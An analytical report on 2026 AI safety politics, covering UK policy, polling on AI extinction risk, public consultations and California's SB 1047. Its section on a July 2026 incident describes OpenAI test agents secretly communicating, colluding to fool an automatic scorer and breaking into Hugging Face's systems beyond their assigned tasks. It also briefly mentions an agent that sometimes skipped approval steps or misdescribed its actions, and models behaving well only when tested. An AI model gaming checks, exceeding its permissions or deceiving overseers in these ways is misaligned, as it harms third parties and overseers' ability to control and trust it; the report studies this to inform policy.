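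The Joint Committee on Human Rights added to that pressure in mid-September by calling for a comprehensive AI bill. A week earlier, the government's update on AI had listed no bill on frontier AI. In November, the business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The day after that committee's report came out, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes his reasons, which included AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and a former Anthropic engineer's warning about extinction.

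Burnham went further than before on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the AI Security Institute's view that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but it is impossible to say how much difference its briefings made, because there were so many other warnings that year, including several break-ins by AI systems.

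10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised a Cabinet committee on AI, new international standards and an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It also promised to pass a bill on cyber security, but announced none on frontier AI. The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to a definition of alignment and human oversight. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee it, so if governments agreed to require it in the compact, they would also have to decide what happens to a company that can't comply.

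## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the polls that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software as an exercise, but Hugging Face was not one of the targets. People explaining misalignment to the public, who had relied largely on laboratory experiments and analogies, could now point to a real company that AI agents had attacked without being told to.

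### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

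Some of the tasks in the exercise were impossible by mistake, so agents could pass them only by cheating. The agents soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

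A reader who follows this account learns a good deal about alignment. The agents behaved much like the shopping-site agent that alters its tests, but on a far larger scale, and they harmed another company. The goal of passing their tests was enough to lead them to do this, without any hatred or desire for freedom. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, which suggests that they hadn't simply misunderstood the rules.

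The account doesn't explain why the agents tried so hard to pass. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions that METR wants outside researchers to examine after such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Until someone answers these questions, the link between the break-in and OpenAI's training of the agents is only a plausible inference.

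The finding about motive is also a judgement. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to examine, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But they could read what the attacking agents wrote while deciding what to do, which is better evidence of motive than the attack alone.

### How news reports described it

Most people heard about the break-in from the news. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that OpenAI's agents "escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems", and that neither company knew at first. Another Reuters story, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, mentioned "AI agents running amok and hacking into corporate computer networks".

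Both descriptions are single sentences in stories about opinion polls, so they aren't enough to judge the rest of the outlets' coverage. But a sentence like this may be all that someone who follows AI casually reads about the attack. The first is accurate and includes the important fact that nobody noticed the attack when it began. Neither sentence explains why the agents acted as they did, so readers have to guess.

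The word "escaped" suggests that the agents wanted to be free, and "running amok" suggests a frenzy. In fact, the agents had worked methodically for days to pass a test. Other readers might conclude that someone at OpenAI carelessly left a security gap, and not ask why the agents looked for a way out.

A reporter could have corrected this in little extra space by adding that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer marked them, because some of their tasks had no honest solution. Readers would then have known that a test score can lead an AI system to do something its developers never wanted.

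### Whether it was a focusing event

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden harm that moves an issue up the public agenda. In 1989, for example, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. The next year, Congress passed an oil spill law that required new tankers to have double hulls. People could see the oil on television and easily understand why a ship might need a second hull.

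The break-in gave the public much less to see or understand. There was no blackened coastline, and the cause lay somewhere in how OpenAI had trained and tested its agents. Cotra, who had spent days reading what the agents wrote to one another, called the incident "a major warning shot", writing in a personal capacity after the investigation. But someone who had read one sentence about it may have thought it was just another computer hack.

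If the break-in was a focusing event, more people should have named AI as an important issue afterwards. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, provides a baseline from a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the break-in, between 29 May and 3 June. Some 27 per cent thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent listed AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, only about 2 per cent did both.

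The title is unfair to these voters, because someone can care about extinction and still worry more about rent or a sick parent. The gap between the two figures shows why concern is a poor measure of a focusing event's effect. Many people already thought AI could be catastrophic, so the event had more room to change how urgent the issue seemed than how concerned people were. Asking about top issues again in August would have been a good way to find out whether it did.

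News of the break-in does not seem to have reached many people at first. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups in July and August had not heard of it. By contrast, 69 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The comparison is rough, since focus groups are small and people may overstate how closely they follow the news, but the September warnings may well have reached more people than the break-in did.

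### How wording turns 33 per cent into 73

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and human extinction at least four times in September and October. Politico commissioned the first poll from Public First, a research firm in London. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

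The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival. Roser (2026) gives the exact question in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Reuters and Ipsos found that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control. The lowest figure was 33 per cent, the share who saw a high risk of extinction in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

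| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | American adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
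| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% said it could |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | How great the risk is that AI's growth will lead to human extinction | 33% high risk |

Different thresholds in the questions explain the gap between 73 and 33 per cent better than a change in opinion, which almost certainly did not fall that far in a few weeks. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, and she would agree with Reuters that AI could get out of control. She might tell Politico that the risk is moderate, but she would probably not tell ABC that it is high. Three of the four polls would count her among the worried,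 with no change in her opinion between them.

Quinnipiac's question has the lowest threshold. The words "could" and "potentially" allow for a remote possibility, and its 73 per cent includes people who were only somewhat concerned. ABC's figure includes only those who chose "high risk". ABC also asked about extinction as one of several risks, and people tend to rate extinction from AI lower when they can compare it with other dangers.

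The results look much more alike when only the strongest answers are counted. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, 37 per cent chose one of the top two answers in Politico's, and 33 per cent saw a high risk in ABC's. Adding Politico's "moderate" answers gives 63 per cent, close to the 62 per cent in the Reuters poll. People can be very concerned about a risk without thinking it high, so the close match among the first three figures is partly luck. Still, roughly a third of Americans seem to have considered the danger serious, and about another third called it possible or somewhat worrying.

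This differs greatly from the headline on Landymore's article, which describes a majority as "terrified". That majority includes the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk, and many people live calmly with moderate risks. Even the most extreme answer is hard to interpret, because the two outlets report it differently. Blaze Media reports that 17 per cent believed AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reports that they were almost certain it could. Someone might be almost certain that a nuclear war could destroy humanity without expecting one.

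The way pollsters recruit people can also inflate extreme answers. Roser compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI, all of which had recruited people at random. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did. Politico's poll was online, and if it used an opt-in panel, some of the 17 per cent may have answered carelessly.

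The answers a poll offers affect its results on policy in the same way. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Evidently, some people who choose a pause over continued development would prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

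Some differences in the results come from the risks themselves rather than the wording of the questions. In the same ABC survey, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 33 per cent for extinction. People found it much easier to believe that AI would break into computers than that it would end humanity, and by October they had several real break-ins to think of.

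However, the hacking result doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of OpenAI's agents. The question covered both misuse and misalignment, since a criminal using AI to rob a bank would also count as AI hacking a secure system. Respondents could therefore answer it without considering the difference.

### People using AI, or AI itself

Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. This question is more useful here than any of the figures on extinction because it separates the two concerns. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose the agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

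The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the sample was about as large as that of Quinnipiac's March poll, which surveyed 1,397 adults, the margin of error for the 19-point gap would be about 1.96 × √((0.52 + 0.33 − 0.19²)/1,397) = 0.047, or 5 points. Weighting the answers to match the population would make the margin somewhat larger, but still far below 19 points.

Quinnipiac released the poll two and a half months after the break-in, and introduced it by referring to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents". Even so soon after the summer's events, most Americans still worried more about what other people would do with AI than about AI's own aims.

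The 52 per cent who were more concerned about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents may be right. Fraudsters already use AI, and a terrorist with a capable model could do enormous harm even if researchers solved alignment completely. The answer doesn't reveal a mistake, but it affects how to read the 73 per cent in the same poll who were concerned about human survival. Since 73 and 52 add up to 125, at least 25 per cent of Americans must have been in both groups. Only 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents, so more than half of those concerned about human survival either considered people the greater danger or did not choose between the two.

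Many of the voters in the 73 per cent might want tougher penalties for criminals, or checks on who can use the most capable models, but a politician who sees only that figure might take it as a demand for laws against loss of control. Tougher penalties and access checks could do a lot of good, but they would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was already supervising the test and no criminal was involved.

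In the CBS News poll, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Respondents could hold both worries without choosing between them, so the other poll's 33 per cent is not the share of Americans who worry about AI acting on its own. Misuse ranked first in both polls.

The 33 per cent figure also does not measure how many people understand misalignment. Some who gave that answer may have been thinking of a robot that comes to hate its makers. The question also offered no obvious answer for an accident like the one in July, in which people with harmless intentions trained agents that did something harmful. Someone who blamed OpenAI for carelessness might have answered "people", even though OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

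Pollsters would be clearer if they asked which is the greater danger, people who deliberately use AI to do harm or AI systems that do harm nobody intended. They could then ask those who chose the second answer how such harm might happen.

Other polls showed that many people expected AI to be hard to control, but not why they expected it. At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligence for them as AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it, and that 58 per cent opposed companies building it. The definition may have prompted some of the pessimism about control, since it is natural to doubt that anyone could control something smarter than themselves,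 even without knowing anything about how AI is trained or tested.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers. Hardly anyone would object to human control as a goal, so the result doesn't show whether people think it will be difficult to achieve. Someone who believes every AI system has an off switch could give the same answer as someone who has read the investigators' report.

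A Russian poll asked about loss of control more directly. From 3 to 6 November, the science website Naked Science and the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda reported that 18 per cent said "definitely justified", 41 per cent "rather justified" and 31 per cent exaggerated. The newspaper gave the total for the first two as "more than 60 per cent", but they add up to 59. Of people over 60, 68 per cent thought the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. Older Russians are unlikely to know more about how developers train AI, so their greater concern probably has another source.

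### Whether the break-in changed opinion

Showing that the break-in changed anyone's mind requires a series of polls that asked the same question before and after it. Several such series exist, and in most of them the answers changed little or had already been shifting for years.

In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53 per cent said so, while the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34 per cent. This is good evidence that Americans did not turn against AI in general over the summer. But the question is about daily life, and someone who became much more afraid of rogue agents could still expect a chatbot to be useful at work.

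The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control is closer to the subject of the break-in. In October, 62 per cent agreed, about the same share as in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in. Between the two polls, agents had broken into real companies and the heads of AI companies had asked for a slowdown. Perhaps these events only confirmed what most voters already believed. Respondents also had no way to say that the danger now seemed greater or closer, so the poll would not have recorded a change from "could happen one day" to "could happen soon".

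In another Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since the question first appeared in March. With 1,277 people in the later poll and a similar number in August, the margin of error for the change would be about 4 points, so the rise may be noise. Both polls came after the break-in, so if the rise was real, the September warnings are a better explanation for it than the break-in.

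Attitudes to AI had been worsening before July. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, an average rise of about a quarter of a percentage point a month. Gallup (2026), in a May survey with Bentley University, found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. A poll that found more concern in September 2026 than a year earlier might therefore have found it even without the break-in.

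The clearest long-term change is among American liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61 per cent by September 2026. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45 to 44 per cent. News of the break-in can't explain the difference unless the two groups heard different versions of it or reacted to it differently.

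Political allegiance may explain more. President Trump, who champions the AI industry, has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. In ABC's October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats but only 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. People who take their view of AI from politicians they trust can change their minds without learning anything new about it, as people did about regulation when a new president took office.

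The September polls are a poor guide to the effects of the July break-in because at least two other recent events could also have raised concern about AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and on 12 September Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace. Politico's poll began the next day, and polls from CBS News, Reuters and The Economist followed within a week. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in The Economist's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

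In Britain, too, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its findings by referring to that week's series of warnings, not to the break-in.

The warnings and the break-in are also hard to separate because people used one to support the other. A voter who heard in September that researchers feared losing control may have believed them because agents had already attacked a real company. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the break-in may have made those leaders' warnings easier to accept, as it seemed to in Engagious's focus groups. Even so, only 26 per cent of Americans in Politico's poll dismissed the warnings as a marketing stunt.

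A pollster could have separated the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings by asking the same questions in June, late August and late September. A rise between the first and second surveys, beyond the earlier trend, would point to the break-in, and a further rise by the third would point to the warnings. The surveys would also have needed a question about what the agents were trying to do. Without it, the results could not distinguish people who learned in August that the agents were trying to outwit a scorer from people who learned only that they had run amok.

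## Public consultations on AI

Opinion polls mostly record what people think before anyone has explained the subject to them. Governments and companies have also consulted the public about AI at greater length, in two main ways. In an open call for comments, an organisation publishes its questions and hears from whoever chooses to write. In a deliberative exercise, organisers recruit a cross-section of people, brief them and let them discuss the subject before they answer.

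The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how chatbots influence their users' views, the poll aims to find out what a small version of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. Participants answer the same questions before and after their discussions, so the organisers can see how far opinions moved. Members of a citizens' assembly, by contrast, write their own proposals.

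An open call for comments can't show what the public would think about alignment if it understood the problem, because the people who respond are seldom typical of the public and haven't been briefed. Deliberative exercises can show this, but only if they brief participants on alignment.

| Exercise | People | Recruitment | Briefing and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House request for comments, 2025 | 10,068 responses | Anyone could write | None |
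| Canadian consultation, 2025 | Over 11,300 | Anyone could answer | None |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 | Weighted draw among volunteers | Four days, in person |
| Stanford forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 | Representative samples in the US and India | Online, with experts |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | Roughly representative sample of US adults | None; participants voted on rules |

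### Two open calls

In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. The request was open-ended but suggested topics such as data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. It listed topics without explaining them, so anyone who wrote about alignment had to know about it already.

An advantage of open calls is that specialists can raise problems officials didn't think to ask about, and some respondents did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites a response by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Members of a citizens' assembly are much less likely to raise a problem that neither they nor the organisers have heard of.

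NITRD, a federal office for computing research, later published 10,068 responses, more than 9,000 of them from individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that nearly all of these individuals were worried about copyright. This doesn't show that copyright is the public's main concern about AI, because writers and artists whose work had gone into training data had a direct reason to respond, while most other people did not.

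The administration published its plan in July. IAPP compared it with the 755 comments from organisations and found that it included the AI education, data centres and cooperation with industry they had called for. The plan contained nothing on copyright or new privacy laws, and no clear safeguards for high-risk uses. It did encourage investment in understanding how AI systems work so that people can control them better, which would help with part of the alignment problem. It is not known whether any comment prompted this.

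Canada's innovation ministry ran a larger consultation in October 2025 to prepare a national AI strategy. The ministry's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (ISED, 2026), reports more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions from over 11,300 people. The average participant therefore answered about six questions.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that 35 per cent of respondents who gave details about themselves worked in IT, technology or cyber security, and another 25 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services. These people may know more about AI than most Canadians, but Field's survey showed that even AI experts are often unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

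The ministry used AI to analyse the responses and took parts of its summary directly from the output. *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article by the technology news site BetaKit, notes that human reviewers checked the analysis but criticises the method as a poor way to build trust in AI. The summary also gave no hard numbers on how many people held each view, so BetaKit ran its own keyword analysis for *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. It found that respondents were about as concerned with AI's harms as with its economic benefits. A keyword analysis can't easily distinguish people who fear deepfakes from people who fear a loss of control.

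Neither government appears to have explained to respondents why alignment is hard. Respondents answered only once, so neither consultation could show whether they had learned anything. The Canadian ministry says the submissions are informing its strategy, but without a count of how many respondents wanted what, outsiders can't check whether it follows the majority's wishes.

### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

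In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people completed a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend. The organisers then drew 40 by lot, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

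In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59 per cent who were that concerned about job losses. The most common concern, at 81 per cent, was malicious use such as hacking.

On the first day, Professor Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs and what open models are. Two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. The next day's hearings covered the transition that AI will bring. Salathé may have mentioned alignment when he explained how AI works, but the final report does not list alignment among the subjects.

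The participants then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. None of the proposals directly addresses loss of control, although the report's preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

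A concern that 63 per cent of respondents shared thus almost disappeared from the proposals. The briefing may have made it seem less pressing, or the participants may have decided that Switzerland could do little about models built abroad. Or they may not have known what to propose, because nobody had explained what makes an AI system hard to control.

At the end, participants reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change. Learning about AI may have made them more optimistic, as Dreksler and colleagues' findings suggest. But the final report doesn't mention a comparison group or a test of participants' knowledge before and after, so the shift could also have come from spending four pleasant days with people who work on AI.

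EPFL presents the proposals as a basis for further debate, and no public authority had promised to act on them.

### Deliberative polls on AI agents and algorithms

In the same month, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI agents for six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. *People Shaping AI*, the lab's report, says that 503 people in the United States and India received briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, had checked the material for balance and accuracy.

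The guiding questions of Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants were happy to give agents repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

Requiring approval is a sensible safeguard against an agent that misunderstands its user. It is less reliable against a misaligned agent, because it relies on the agent to stop and ask, and then to describe truthfully what it is about to do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model sometimes failed to do either in tests. Participants who knew this could happen might have wanted a safeguard that did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

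Neither Stanford's nor Meta's summary mentions the difficulty of alignment or a test of participants' knowledge. Meta calls the forum a possible blueprint for further consultation, but its account names no product that the company changed as a result.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran another deliberative poll in October 2025, with the comparison group that the Swiss assembly lacked. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273, with smaller groups from Colorado. The poll covered a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, not general-purpose AI systems. The same design would work well for alignment if the organisers added a briefing on it and a few questions that required people to apply what they had learned.

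### Choosing values and instilling them

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the exercise that sounds closest to alignment. They asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Anthropic compiled the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for a model to follow.

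The sponsor, Anthropic, trained a model on the public's principles (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore notes that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than the standard model's. But she adds that the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 was written by a small internal team with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, and without public input.

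Participants decided which values a model should have, on the assumption that Anthropic could give it those values. For example, they might vote for a rule that a chatbot should tell users the truth even when it is unwelcome. In constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, another model compares possible answers with the written principles, and training reinforces the ones it rates higher. The chatbot may learn to be truthful, or it may learn only to seem truthful to the grading model, and the constitution would contain the public's rule either way.

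The less biased answers show that developers can influence a model's behaviour with written principles, but can't yet guarantee that it will always follow them. A public vote can help choose the principles, but it cannot solve the engineering problem of making a model follow them reliably.

The public can still contribute to decisions about the problem. A panel that understood it could discuss how much evidence a company should need before releasing a system, who should judge that evidence, and what benefits people would give up while they waited. Engineers have no special authority on these questions, because they are about acceptable risk. But the questions make little sense to anyone who thinks a programmer can simply type the rules into an AI. None of the five exercises appears to have covered them.

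### Whether consultation is worth the trouble

Landemore's main argument for consultation is legitimacy. A few companies and governments are making decisions about AI that will affect everyone, and she thinks the public should have a say first. She proposes a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which already reach about a billion people a month, followed by online deliberation and eventually a global citizens' assembly. The chatbot stage could produce a draft within months. She acknowledges that chatbots' own values could distort their summaries of what people want, so people would have to correct the draft through discussion.

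She sees more public participation as the remedy both for AI escaping human control and for governments losing their sovereignty. For loss of control, it is only a partial remedy. The public could decide that nobody should build a system until scientists know how to control it, and that decision would matter a great deal. But if people only tell companies what AI should never do, the companies still have to find a way to make it obey.

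A second argument is that deliberation produces better-informed judgements. According to *DeliberationBench*, studies of deliberative polls on other subjects have often found large changes in average opinion and measurable gains in knowledge. Discussion can also reduce political polarisation on complex policy questions, which would be useful now that Americans' views of AI increasingly follow party lines. If strong public buy-in became a condition for developing superintelligence, a deliberative poll, unlike an ordinary one, could show whether people who understood the risks supported its development.

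Critics reply that the organisers decide what participants deliberate about. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this objection to deliberative polls, whose participants choose between options set in advance. The Swiss assembly partly avoided this problem by letting members choose their own issues. The organisers still chose the speakers, and one of the members' proposals was long-term funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the public already trusted universities, so the members might have made the same proposal without EPFL's influence. Organisers of a consultation on alignment could reduce the risk of bias by having an optimist and a pessimist write the briefing together. Having outsiders check the briefing for accuracy, as Stanford did, would not help if it left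 out alignment altogether.

Another objection is that too few people take part. If 20 members of a 40-person assembly support a proposal, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.155. Support in the whole population could therefore be from about 35 to 65 per cent, even if the members were a random sample. An assembly is better suited to producing reasons and proposals than to measuring opinion, and a larger deliberative poll could then measure support for the proposals.

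Open calls for comment also attract few responses. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three government calls for comment on AI, which drew 510 responses in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics. Aaronson and Moreno found that all three governments supplied some background material but did too little to publicise the calls or to give citizens the information they needed to respond.

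Alignment may also seem too technical for such an exercise. In late 2025, Waind, Porter and Kashef tested ways of briefing 22 people in England who knew little about AI (*Let's talk AI*). The briefings were about AI trained on sensitive data, but participants kept returning to ChatGPT, according to DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026). Talking about chatbots could be useful in a briefing on alignment, because a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users is a good example of the problem.

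The most serious objection to public consultations is that sponsors ignore the results. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in all three countries were unresponsive to what they heard. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 American federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The rest did accompany a change, so commenting is not always futile. Detailed comments probably have the best chance of influencing a rule, since former regulators told researchers that they valued data and technical recommendations. But Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 of the 13,698 AI comments they collected as too short to contain much substance, and individuals wrote about 80 per cent of those.

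Fortune (2023) recounts how Irish citizens' assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums and changes to the constitution. Once voters had approved same-sex marriage, the state knew how to put the decision into practice. An AI company could promise to adopt whatever rules a panel chose, but it could not yet promise that its model would always follow them. It could, however, promise not to release the model until the company had produced the evidence the panel asked for.

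## From public concern to law in the United States

In polls between 2024 and 2026, most Americans said they wanted AI regulated. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Some states had passed their own, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those of California, New York and Illinois.

Public opinion can lead to a law by at least three routes. Voters can press legislators, who want to keep their seats. Legislators can become convinced themselves, which is the aim of ControlAI's briefings. Or companies can change their conduct because they expect a law, which makes it easier for legislators to require the same of all companies.

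Each route should leave different evidence. If voters are responsible, politicians should change their positions when election results and polls shift. If legislators understand the problem, their bills should deal with details that few voters have heard of, such as models that can recognise when they are being tested. If companies are adapting, their conduct should change before the law does.

### California's vetoed bill

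State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The definition included serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, so the bill covered harm from a system's own conduct as well as from misuse.

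SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which makes most sense if they might not know beforehand how a model will behave. To that extent, the bill presupposed that alignment was unsolved. But its ban on risky releases relied largely on tests to reveal the risk, and tests cannot easily do so if a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

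Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After legislators adopted some of Anthropic's amendments, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Both sides also claimed public support. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, described SB 1047 to Californians as a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take appropriate precautions. In July 2024, 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it, and support reached 70 per cent in the institute's poll at the end of August.

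A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. In its question, the group told respondents that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats. It also told them that some people expected companies to leave California and take jobs with them.

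The Chamber's question was less accurate than the institute's. Very few small startups spend $100 million training a model, and legislators removed the proposed regulatory division from the bill that August. The institute's question was fairer, but it left out costs, and hardly anyone objects to tests and precautions described without them. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were judging only the two or three sentences in front of them. Neither question explained why a company might need to be able to shut down its own model.

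Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk.

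The second complaint is reasonable for misuse and for most products, where the danger depends on what people do with the product. It is less convincing for misalignment, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them.

The governor vetoed the bill even though most people seemed to like it when they heard a favourable description of it. This doesn't show that lobbying changed his mind. Some of his reasons resembled the industry's, but his argument about smaller models supports a broader law, which the companies did not want either.

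### What SB 53 kept

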